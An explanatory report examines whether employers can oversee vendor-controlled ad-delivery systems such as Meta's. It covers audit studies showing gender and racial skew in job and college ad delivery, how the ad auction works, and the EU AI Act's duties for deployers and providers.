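# Can downstream deployers meaningfully oversee vendor-controlled optimizing AI systems?

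## Who controls what when a company buys an optimizing AI system?

Organisations often buy AI systems rather than build them. The seller usually keeps the model, the data it learned from and the power to change either. The buyer uses the system on its own customers, patients or job applicants, and in some places is also legally responsible for overseeing it. Many of these systems optimize, meaning they choose the action that scores highest on some measured quantity, such as clicks. Online advertising is the best-measured example, partly because anyone with a small budget can buy an ad and check who saw it.

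An employer can open a Facebook job ad to every adult in the UK and still have it shown almost entirely to men. In 2021, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's ad delivery with four ads that linked to real vacancies. Its only instruction about the audience was that adults in the UK should see the ads, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. The audience was 96% men for the mechanic ad and 75% men for the pilot ad. It was 95% women for the nursery nurse ad and 77% women for the psychologist ad. More than 40% of Facebook's users were women, so the mix of users cannot explain the mechanic figure. Facebook replied that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in".

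Global Witness later ran similar tests elsewhere and attributed the choice of who saw the ads, among the adults it had specified, entirely to the company's algorithm (*New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have since found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over the delivery of job ads. Dotto covered the Dutch decision for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). Meta disputes the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

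### Provider and deployer, targeting and delivery

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the organisation that builds an AI system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The table of definitions published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". On Facebook, Meta is the provider. The employer is arguably the deployer, since it launches the campaign, pays for it and hires from whoever responds, but it has rather little authority over what the system does. Identifying the provider can also be difficult when development is outsourced, and *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it takes careful analysis to say how much control over that development makes an organisation a provider.

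A second distinction, more important here, is between targeting and ad delivery. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad; in delivery, the platform's automated system chooses which of those people do see it. When *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) separated the two, most concern about discrimination in advertising was about targeting, such as advertisers using the platform's tools to exclude an ethnic group. Global Witness did not narrow its targeting, so the 96% arose in delivery.

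Meta responded to the 2023 findings about ad delivery by pointing to its targeting rules, which don't let advertisers target job ads by gender. Those rules stop an employer from deliberately excluding women, but they don't stop the delivery system from showing women the ad less often. They also remove a setting that a well-meaning employer might have used to make the audience more balanced.

### How an auction picks the audience

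To set up a campaign, an employer supplies the ad (a headline, text, an image and a link), an audience, a budget and a goal. The employer picks the goal from a menu that Meta writes. For a campaign that seeks clicks on a link, Meta's *Bidding overview* lists link clicks as the default and four alternatives: views of the page behind the link, engagement with the post, impressions (how often the ad appears) and reach (how many different people see it). Meta uses the chosen goal "to decide which people get your ad". The goals on the menu count views, responses or sales. None refers to the make-up of the audience, so an employer that wants applicants of both sexes cannot include that in the goal.

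From here on the platform does the work. Each time a user comes across a free ad slot, Meta's system goes through roughly these steps, which the help pages of Instagram and Meta's developer documentation describe:

1. It gathers every ad whose chosen audience includes that user.
2. It places a bid for each ad on the advertiser's behalf.
3. Its models estimate how likely this user is to take the action the advertiser wants, and how good the ad is.
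4. It combines these numbers into a "total value" for each ad and shows the user the ad with the highest total.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a particular user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking a link. According to Instagram's page, the models may use the user's activity both on and off Meta's services. The quality score reflects factors such as whether people hide the ad and whether it uses sensational language. The bid is an amount of money per action, so multiplying it by the action rate gives the expected value of showing the ad once.

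An optimizing system's objective is the quantity it is set to maximise, which here is the total value. The employer's choice from the menu determines which action the bid pays for and which action the models predict, and Meta controls the rest of the formula.

Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a ranking by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, which are much the same factors that Meta uses. The formula leaves out some complications of real auctions. Ali and colleagues mention that platforms avoid showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and that they may spread a budget over the life of a campaign, which affects the auctions an ad enters. As of 2019, the platforms had documented little about how they did either.

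### Who sets the numbers

According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls all three inputs to the formula, including the bid, and hides them from the advertiser. Advertisers generally set a budget, and the platform bids for them separately for each user. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* explains that the system bids higher on impressions that are more likely to serve the advertiser's goal.

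The advertiser does have some control over bids. Meta's *Bid Strategy* offers a bid cap, which the system will not exceed, and a cost cap, a target for the average cost per result that Meta tries to meet but does not guarantee. An advertiser with a bid cap therefore knows the maximum bid, but not the actual bid in any given auction. Meta can also alter bids for its own purposes. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it adjusts bids on housing ads so that the audience that sees an ad more closely resembles the eligible audience (the users who fit the targeting and could have seen it). It does not report those adjustments to advertisers either.

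An example, with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, shows the effect these hidden numbers can have. Suppose the mechanic ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score of 0.02, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women would click on it.

- For a man, the total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22.
- For a woman, it is 10 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.17.

If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.20 for everyone, the mechanic ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. The employer set no preference, the formula contains no term for sex, and the prediction might even be accurate. Men in the example are only a third more likely to click than women, but each auction has one winner, so a modest difference in predicted interest produces an audience with no women. On a real platform, predictions and rival ads vary from person to person, so the ad would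 win some auctions for women and lose some for men.

In the same example, the employer would struggle to work out what had happened. The ad breaks even with its rival at a bid of $9 for men and $12 for women. Below $9 it reaches nobody, between $9 and $12 it reaches only men, and above $12 it reaches both sexes. A bid above $12 would solve the problem, but to find that out the employer would need to know the current bid, both click rates and the strength of the competition, and Meta discloses none of these. An employer that set a bid cap of $11 to save money would shut women out without any sign that it had done so.

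The employer also could not infer the cause from the audience the ad reached. Suppose men and women were equally likely to click, at 2%, but rival advertisers valued women more, so that the total to beat was 0.20 for men and 0.25 for women. The employer would again see an all-male audience in its report on the mechanic ad, although the remedy might be quite different.

Meta reports a good deal about results. Ali and colleagues could track impressions, reach and clicks while their ads were running, with breakdowns by age, gender and location. Meta didn't provide a breakdown by race, and Imana and colleagues still had to infer race from location in their 2025 work. The table summarizes these points for Meta's platforms.

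| Element | What the platform holds | What the advertiser holds |
|---|---|---|
| Objective menu | Writes the list of goals and the total-value formula | Picks one goal from the list |
| Training data | Records of what users do on and off its services | Contributes some, for example when people buy on its website after seeing an ad |
| Model | Builds and updates it; computes action rates and quality scores | No access |
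| Bids | Sets the bid in each auction | Sets the budget and, if it wishes, a cap |
| Reporting | Decides which figures and breakdowns exist | Reads results by age, gender and location, but not by race; sees no individual bids |
| Stop button | Can change or halt delivery for everyone | Can pause its own campaign |

Much of this division has a reasonable commercial basis. An advertiser seldom knows which strangers will care about its ad, and it pays the platform to find them. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes skewed delivery as an expected feature of platforms that steer ads towards the people most likely to engage with them. Skew here means a difference between the people who saw an ad and a stated baseline, such as the local population. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that promoted help for small businesses through Google's search ads and wanted to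 reach men and women equally. Delivery was consistently skewed towards users whom Google had labelled male. The agency had bought a system that looks for likely clicks rather than equal access, so this skew could arise without anyone making a mistake.

### See, change, refuse

Under the AI Act, human oversight means that people monitor a system and can understand it and intervene. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what an overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do: interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, override or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The word "oversee" covers all of these abilities, so it helps to ask separately whether a deployer can see the outcome, change it, and refuse the system altogether.

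The employer with the mechanic ad can partly see how the ad is delivered. Its report includes gender figures, but only after the ad has started to run and some of the money has been spent. The report would not show a similar imbalance by race. It also gives only totals, so the employer never learns that a particular woman was online at noon and that its ad lost the auction to be shown to her.

That gap also limits what the employer can change. A manager can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist because the decision is in front of them. In ad delivery, the employer never sees the individual decisions, so it cannot override them in this way. It can swap the picture, raise the budget or choose another goal, and any of these may shift the audience, but it cannot inspect the calculation that uses these inputs. Demographic targeting would be the most direct setting to adjust, but it is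 unavailable where it would matter most. Corpus and Koenecke note that platforms do not permit US advertisers to apply it to job, housing or credit ads.

Refusing to run an ad doesn't get it to more women, even though refusal looks like the strongest of the three powers because an advertiser can pause a campaign whenever it likes. Pausing only takes the ad away from the men who were seeing it, and the auction continues with other ads. The employer has to reach women some other way, and moving to another platform may not help much if that platform also ranks ads by predicted response. Staying off platforms altogether has become unusual, at least in the Netherlands. *Onderzoek onder werkgevers naar werving- en selectie-algoritmes*, a survey on recruitment algorithms by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, found that 96% of employers spread their vacancies through platforms such as LinkedIn.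 It also found that employers hardly check these systems for fairness, so it seems likely that many never look even at the figures they do have.

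## Does the optimizer produce outcomes the advertiser never asked for?

An employer whose report shows an almost entirely male audience cannot tell whether the cause was the platform's predictions, rival bids or the mix of people online. For years, nobody else outside the platforms could either. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019 over discrimination in housing ads, the company replied, according to Ali and colleagues, that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. The researchers' own experiments, published the same year, provided some evidence that it did.

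### Changing one thing at a time

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on ads for their experiments. They ran several ads at the same time with the same targeting and varied one feature. The ads faced the same rivals in the auction and the same mix of people online, so an uneven mix would affect them all alike. Any difference in their audiences must therefore come from the varied feature together with the platform's response to it.

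For many of the gender tests, the researchers generated lists of a million random North American phone numbers and uploaded them to Facebook, which matched about 220,000 users on each list. This gave them interchangeable audiences that barely overlapped, so copies of an ad would not bid against each other. They repeated some tests targeting all adult users in the US and found similar skews.

In one experiment, the same ad ran at daily budgets from $1 to $50, with nothing else changed. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. When the ad was open to all US users, the share of men fell steadily as the budget rose, with a strong correlation of −0.88. An advertiser that cut its budget would therefore have reached a smaller share of women without changing any setting related to sex.

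Next, the researchers varied the content. They ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with the same budget, both open to all US adults. The bodybuilding ad reached an audience of over 75% men on average, and the cosmetics ad reached over 90% women. To find out which part was responsible, they stripped each ad down to a blank white image and a link, then put the parts back. With only the link, the audiences were 48% and 40% men. The headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought back nearly all of the skew.

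They also swapped the two pictures while the ads were running. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, although the rates at which men and women clicked on the ads had not changed significantly. Facebook's system seemed to be responding to the picture itself, before it had much evidence of how users would react.

### Pictures that people could not see

If software was sorting the pictures, it should also work on pictures that people cannot see. Ali and colleagues took five photographs that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. The researchers showed the ads to themselves and confirmed that each copy appeared on Facebook as a white square, though the image file still contained the data of the original photograph. They ran the visible pictures, the near-transparent copies and five blank images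 together, with the same headline, text and link.

When the target audience was all US users, about 60% of the people shown the "male" pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the "female" pictures, whether or not the pictures were visible to people. The gap was smaller for the phone-number audiences, roughly 43% compared with 39%, perhaps because the system had fewer people to choose from.

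No user could have reacted to a photograph that looked like a white square, so the gap must have come from automatic classification. In effect, the system had sorted people by sex before anyone responded to the ad. The experiment doesn't show how the classifier works or that its predictions were wrong. The classifier may have learned from real clicks on similar pictures.

### Jobs and homes

Bodybuilding and cosmetics are not protected opportunities, so the researchers then tested ads for eleven kinds of job. For each job they ran five versions, with a picture of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or no person. They ran all the ads for 24 hours with the same audience and budget, and asked Facebook to find people who would click.

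In the most extreme cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90% male and 72% white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. The audience for janitor ads was over 65% women and over 75% Black. The lumber and taxi ads had the same eligible audience, ran at the same time and faced the same competing ads, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain the difference between the audiences they reached.

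The housing ads' audiences differed little by gender but a good deal by race. Some ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, and others reached one that was only 51% Black. A plain ad that linked to Google's homepage, run at the same time, reached a share of Black users similar to the 72%. Compared with that ad, the 51% audiences were the unusual ones, even though they were closer to the researchers' target list, which was half Black and half white. A deployer that compares its results with the wrong baseline could easily try to correct the wrong campaign.

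Ali and colleagues limit their findings to the ads they ran and don't claim that lumber ads in general would have the same results. They also don't regard every skew as a wrong, and they treat a skewed cosmetics ad quite differently from a skewed job ad.

### Relevance, competition and real differences in interest

Corpus and Koenecke distinguish three causes of skew: predicted relevance, competition and baseline engagement. Each enters the auction at a different point.

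Predicted relevance affects ad delivery through the estimated action rate. The near-transparent pictures isolate this cause fairly well, since the ads differed only in what the classifier could detect.

Baseline engagement means a real difference in how often groups respond. If men click on a certain ad more often, a perfectly accurate model will show it to more men. From outside, this is hard to tell apart from a stereotyped prediction, because an advertiser sees clicks only from people the platform chose to show the ad to and never learns whether the others would have clicked.

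Competition can skew an audience even when predictions are equal, as in the earlier example where rivals valued women more. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a pattern of this kind when they ran a Facebook ad about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 191 countries. The ad was open to men and women over 18, with the same maximum bid per click for both. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men saw it 45% more often.

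The data gave little support to three likely explanations for why fewer women than men saw the ad. Women who saw it clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of views against 0.131%), so the system did not appear to have learned that women were uninterested. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men, and the gap did not clearly track World Bank measures of women's education and employment in each country.

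Price was a better explanation, as Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, against an average of 45 cents. The gap was largest between the ages of 25 and 44. Data from a separate online retailer suggested a possible reason, since women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their basket. Retailers may therefore pay more to reach women, which raises the price of showing women an ad for STEM careers. Neither the retailers nor the STEM advertiser intends that result. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the algorithm's code would not have helped much, since a reader would probably have found only an instruction to keep the advertiser's costs down.

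The click rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only the women Facebook selected. If the system showed the ad only to the women most likely to click, their click rate would be high even if women in general were less interested. Lambrecht and Tucker partly addressed this concern with a small survey of 152 Americans, in which men and women who saw the ad rated their own likelihood of clicking almost identically. They still call their evidence on competition "suggestive rather than conclusive". Ali and colleagues strengthened that evidence when they tested the competition explanation by varying the budget, and found that the share of women in the audience rose when the advertiser could pay more.

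Lambrecht and Tucker also ran similar ads in the US on three other platforms. The table leaves out users whose gender was unknown.

| Platform | Women's share of views | Women's click rate | Men's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 44% | 0.167% | 0.131% |
| Google Display Network | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% |
| Twitter | 44% | not reported | not reported |

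Men saw the ad more often than women on every platform, but perhaps not always for the same reason. Instagram had by far the largest gap, and it was the only platform where men clicked more. Clicks from women there also cost nearly twice as much. Women's lower engagement and the higher price of their clicks may both have pushed the ad towards men, but an advertiser with only these figures could not tell how much each contributed.

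### Does the skew just follow qualifications?

Lumber companies employ mostly men, so a platform could reply that its system was selecting people who can do the work. US law partly supports that reply, because it lets employers state a preference based on genuine requirements of the job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to address it. They looked for pairs of jobs, each at a different employer, that require much the same qualifications but attract different proportions of men and women.

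The clearest pair of job ads is for delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. The jobs have similar requirements, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If a platform matched people to jobs on qualifications alone, both ads should reach about the same share of women, but if it had learned from the existing make-up of the two workforces, the Instacart ad should reach a larger share.

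The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with neutral text and images and $50 per ad. They repeated every test on three different audiences, first with the conversions goal, which tells the platform to look for people likely to act on the ad. On Facebook, they then ran the pairs again with the reach goal. The table counts the runs, out of three, in which the gap between the paired ads was statistically significant (too large to put down to chance).

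| Job | Pair, with women's share of the workforce | Facebook, conversions | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2%) and Instacart (over 50%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) and Netflix (35% of technical staff) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) and Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

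On Facebook, all nine runs with the conversions goal skewed in the same direction as the existing workforce. Differences in qualifications cannot explain the skew, because the same people were eligible to see both ads and were about equally qualified for both jobs.

The LinkedIn result needs more caution. To decide whether a gap was significant, Imana and colleagues calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

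where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women who saw each ad, s is the share across both ads, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as skew. In one of the LinkedIn runs, women made up 49% of the Domino's audience and 54% of the Instacart audience, among the 900 views for which the researchers could infer sex. That gives a Z of about 1.6, so the run counts as unskewed. With so few views, the gap would have had to reach about 6.5 percentage points to register. LinkedIn's delivery was clearly more even than Facebook's, but the test could have missed a skew of a few points.

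The pairs on Facebook also control for qualifications but not for interest. Women might like the idea of working for Instacart more than for Domino's, in which case the system would have predicted their interest correctly. A difference in interest would still not be a difference in ability to do the job, which is the defence the test was meant to examine.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) later applied the method to race and college ads. In the US, Black students make up 25% of students at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Researchers have linked for-profit colleges to higher loan defaults and lower earnings, so it matters who sees their ads. The audit paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, all of which offered online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more. For example,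 it paired Strayer University, where 79% of students were Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% were.

The researchers ran the ads on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024. Each ad showed a campus or a logo, and the headlines were identical except for the college's name. In all six runs, Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit ad's audience than of the public college's, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The differences were moderate. In one Strayer run, the gap was 7 percentage points. A comparable run using pictures of students from the colleges' real ads produced a gap of 11 points.

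They then tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over marketing or recruitment. DeVry University's ad reached an audience that was 52% Black, against 44% for the paired public university's ad. The difference was significant in two of the three pairs. The researchers acknowledge that familiarity with a college's name, or family ties to it, could account for part of the pattern. But the colleges were not elite, and the audience was a random sample of people in states to which the colleges had no particular link. If a college had wanted to recruit more evenly than in the past, the system would have steered its ads back towards the kinds of students it already had.

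### Which findings have later tests repeated?

Later tests have supported the central result of 2019, that Facebook skews the delivery of job ads by gender even when the advertiser targets everyone. Imana and colleagues note that the research group AlgorithmWatch reproduced it with European users in 2020, and their own audit found it again in 2021. Global Witness found similar results in the UK and elsewhere. The education audit replicated the finding on race with a different kind of ad, and also supported the earlier finding that an ad's picture affects who sees it.

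These audits did less to follow up on two of the more striking experiments. Both audits with paired ads gave every ad the same $50, so they cannot show whether a small budget still lowers the share of women in an ad's audience. Neither audit used near-transparent pictures, which look like white squares to people. Image classifiers have changed a lot since 2019, and Meta's current one may not respond to such pictures in the same way.

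The US job figures are also dated because Meta has since changed how it delivers these ads. In 2023 it began applying the Variance Reduction System, the bid adjustments agreed in its 2022 settlement, to housing ads and then to job and credit ads. The 90% male audience for lumber jobs was measured before that change. The system does not cover education ads, as Imana and colleagues point out, so their 2023–24 results are a better guide to how Meta delivers ads when nobody has required a correction.

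More recent evidence comes from automated bidding on Google Search. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke ran two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. The campaigns had the same settings, except that Google was instructed to maximise clicks in one and conversions in the other. A conversion here meant a second click on the agency's website. Among users Google labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of the views in the clicks campaign and 48.6% in the conversions campaign. The balance moved back and forth from week to week.

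The skew towards men is small next to those in the Facebook experiments, and its cause is less certain. Men clicked more often in the clicks campaign, so optimizing for clicks could have led the system to favour them. But the agency compared its audience with the state's population and ran no second ad alongside as a control. If more men than women were searching for business terms, the audience would have skewed towards men even if Google's predictions had no effect. Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the reason. Agencies running ordinary campaigns will usually be unable to isolate it either, since they have no reason to pay for the extra ads that a controlled experiment needs.

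### Is skew simply efficient matching?

A defender of the platforms could accept all of this and argue that nothing is wrong, because people see ads that interest them, advertisers waste less money, and equalizing the audience would mean showing ads to people who will ignore them. That argument seems largely right for bodybuilding and cosmetics ads.

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, estimated what equality would cost. They simulated a platform that decides, for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, whether to show each person an ad for something like a job or to use the space for something else. If the advertiser pays α for a click, the person's chance of clicking is p, and the alternative is worth β to the platform, then the platform earns most by showing the ad whenever

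p > β / α

The researchers then required the platform to treat the two groups equally, under several definitions of equality, and measured how much value it lost. The platform lost nothing when men and women had the same interest and the same alternatives. When women were much less likely to click (0.5% on average, against 4.8% for men), showing the ad to equal shares of both groups lost the platform 4% of the value it drew from those ad slots. The loss was far smaller under other definitions. For example, it was about 0.01% when the ad had to reach equal shares of the men and women who would have clicked on it.

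The efficiency argument is therefore partly right. Where interest really differs, equal exposure reduces efficiency, and a regulator could choose a standard that reduces it less. But the 4% figure comes from an extreme case in which men were almost ten times as likely to click. The simulation also assumes that the platform accurately predicts each person's chance of clicking, which outsiders cannot check on a real platform. Baumann and colleagues describe the delivery of opportunity ads as "inherently unfair", because platforms pursue their own returns, and they do not offer their results as a defence of skew.

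The argument is much weaker when the skew comes from competition. Suppose α is 0.20 and β is 0.03 for men but 0.06 for women, because other advertisers will pay twice as much to reach women. The platform then shows the job ad to men whose chance of clicking is above 15%, but to women only if theirs is above 30%. A man with a 16% chance of clicking sees the ad, while a woman with a 25% chance doesn't. This is efficient for the platform, which sells her attention to a higher bidder, but the employer loses a more likely applicant, and the result is hard to describe as matching people to the jobs that interest them.

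An employer wants to hire someone who can do the job and will take it, but the system optimizes for clicks, which happen several steps earlier. Even accurate click predictions are therefore only partly useful to the employer. If women click less on ads for lumber jobs because they have seldom seen other women in such work, a system that learns from those clicks will show them fewer of these ads, giving them fewer chances to change their minds.

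### Did the advertiser choose it after all?

Platforms could also answer that the advertiser did ask for this outcome, because it chose the picture and chose clicks as its goal when it knew, or could have found out, that groups click at different rates.

The reach runs on Facebook are the best test of the first half. An employer that selects reach asks for as many viewers as possible, regardless of who clicks. The gaps between the paired ads shrank under this goal, which suggests that the conversions goal had been adding to the skew, but seven of the nine reach runs were still significantly skewed. Both ads in a pair faced the same competition, so the remaining difference must have come from how Facebook's system treated their content. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform is responsible for skew under the reach goal.

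Choosing a goal is also a poor way to choose an audience, because the advertiser cannot foresee which audience a goal will produce. In the Google campaigns, the conversions campaign did not consistently favour women, even though women who saw the ad were slightly more likely than men to convert. The agency had to spend on both of its goals for months before it could see that they produced different audiences.

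Advertisers bear some responsibility for the pictures they choose. If a college illustrates its ads mainly with Black students, or a builder shows only men on its sites, people would notice that choice as well as software. The education audit suggests that such choices widen the gap, but neutral pictures did not remove it. In the 2019 experiments, a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad with no picture or text still differed by 8 percentage points, apparently because of the websites they linked to. An employer that replaces a stereotyped photograph can still hardly avoid linking to its own website.

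An advertiser also cannot detect this skew by looking at its ads. The ads with near-transparent pictures would have looked identical to any human reviewer, but the share of men in their audiences differed by about 15 percentage points.

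## What does the law ask of a deployer?

An employer that cannot tell why its job ad reached mostly men may still have a legal duty to oversee the system that chose the audience. The EU's AI Act sets out such a duty in detail. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to uses it treats as high-risk. For those uses, the provider must design and document the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must do the overseeing.

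### Job ads count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its employment category covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that ad targeting is included because an algorithm that tailors an ad's placement determines who hears about the vacancy.

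The Commission put the draft out for consultation in May 2026. The draft treats a job-ad system that profiles users (evaluates or predicts things about them from their personal data) as high-risk in every case. A system without profiling is also high-risk if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or could lead to discrimination. One of the draft's examples is a social media system, closely resembling Facebook, that analyses browsing patterns and user characteristics, takes targeting criteria from advertisers and works out which users to prioritise. A provider can't take such a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the results, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

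The draft excludes from this category ads placed purely by context, such as a mechanic vacancy that every visitor to a car-repair website sees. It also excludes employer branding, meaning ads that present a company as a good place to work without mentioning a vacancy, even if a system optimises who sees them. A garage that advertises its friendly workshop could therefore reach an audience as skewed as the mechanic ad's, through the same delivery system, and have no obligations under these rules. According to the draft, the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and it doesn't include ads for housing or college courses, so the skew that Imana and colleagues found in education ads appears to fall outside it.

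### Article 26, duty by duty

Assuming for now that the employer is the deployer, its main duties are in Article 26. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act adopted in July 2026, did not change those duties, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The deployer's first duty is to take measures to use the system according to its instructions for use. The provider writes those instructions, so it largely defines proper use. An employer that followed them and still reached an audience of 96% men would not have broken this duty.

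A deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the mechanic ad, that might be a recruiter who understands the delivery report and can pause the campaign without asking permission. This duty depends less on the provider than the others do. The Omnibus weakened a separate duty in Article 4, which covers AI systems of any risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they need only take measures to support staff in learning about it, without having to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

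The deployer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control" over it. The employer controls the picture, the text, the link and the chosen audience, so the duty might cover a photograph that shows only men at work. It would not cover the platform's records of what users clicked on.

The deployer must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. It must report a serious incident immediately. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a skewed job ad could qualify if the skew amounted to unlawful discrimination.

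It is hard for the employer to know when it has a reason, because Article 26 sets no threshold for skew. An audience of 96% men for an ad open to everyone would probably be enough to raise the question. If the audience were 60% men, the employer might reasonably assume that more men than women were online that week.

The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs it controls. In advertising, the platform holds the record of each auction, so the employer can save little beyond its campaign reports.

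Public bodies have extra duties. A city council that advertises for bus drivers must check that the system is in the EU's database of high-risk systems and must not use it if it isn't. Under Article 27, the council must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before using it. Private organisations that provide public services must do this assessment too, but an ordinary garage doesn't have to.

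A careful employer could perform all of these duties without changing who sees its ad. Apart from suspension, the duties are mostly to watch, record and report.

### What the provider has to supply

How much an employer learns from its monitoring depends on what Article 13 requires the instructions to contain. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the oversight measures and any known circumstances in which normal use may put fundamental rights at risk. They must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for particular groups of people.

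For an ad system, the information on groups could be the most useful of these. An employer that knew how delivery of mechanic ads usually differed between men and women could compare its own report with that pattern. But the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate, and the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, which the provider also specifies. If the stated purpose is to find people likely to click, a system that finds mostly men may be performing well by that definition.

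Article 14, on human oversight, also makes the deployer depend on the provider. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out, so it chooses both kinds. Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own staff and resources, but to carry out the measures "indicated by the provider". The provider must also give overseers the abilities described earlier, such as stopping the system, but only "as appropriate and proportionate", and overseers may find those abilities hard to use.

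The provider has the duties that directly address bias. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 15 requires it to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An ad system that learns from the clicks of people it selected to see ads seems a clear example.

The amended Act also contains a new Article 4a, which lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could in principle help fill the gap in Meta's reporting on race, but an advertiser has no such data about the people who saw its ad. Article 4a also bars passing the data to another party, so a platform that collected it under this exception could not hand over individual records, though it could perhaps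 still publish totals. Article 4a permits this kind of checking but does not require it.

Sometimes the provider lacks information as well. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to study a recruitment tool that uses another company's general-purpose AI model to read CVs and score applicants. The tool's provider has to show that the whole system complies, but the company that made the model may hold the technical details needed to do so. Punzi and colleagues argue that the employer then lacks this information too and struggles to oversee the tool. They base this on legal analysis and a simplified example, and haven't measured how often it happens.

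*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related criticism about AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It argues that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that duties based on the provider's disclosures don't solve the problem of responsibility spread over many companies. The assumption of stability also fits ad delivery poorly, because rival bids and predicted click rates can change within hours while written instructions stay the same.

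A deployer could get more information about a high-risk system by becoming its provider. Under Article 25, this happens when the deployer substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. An employer that uses the system as instructed has no equivalent right under Article 26, although it needs much the same information to know what to look for.

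### Who is the deployer of an ad system?

All of this assumes that the employer is the deployer, which is uncertain. A deployer must use the system under its own authority, but the Act doesn't define authority. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret it as responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. This interpretation is of limited help here because the employer decides to run the campaign, but the platform runs the delivery system whether or not this employer advertises.

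The best argument for treating the employer as the deployer is an analogy with other software. A company that screens CVs with a vendor's online tool has no access to the model, can't change the training data and may not know when the vendor updates it, yet few people would doubt that the company is a deployer. If having little control meant a company wasn't a deployer, most buyers of AI services wouldn't be deployers, and Article 26 would apply to hardly anyone. The article also seems to have been written with such deployers in mind, since it limits the duties on input data and logs to what the deployer controls. And the employer is the one doing the recruiting, the activity that makes the system high-risk.

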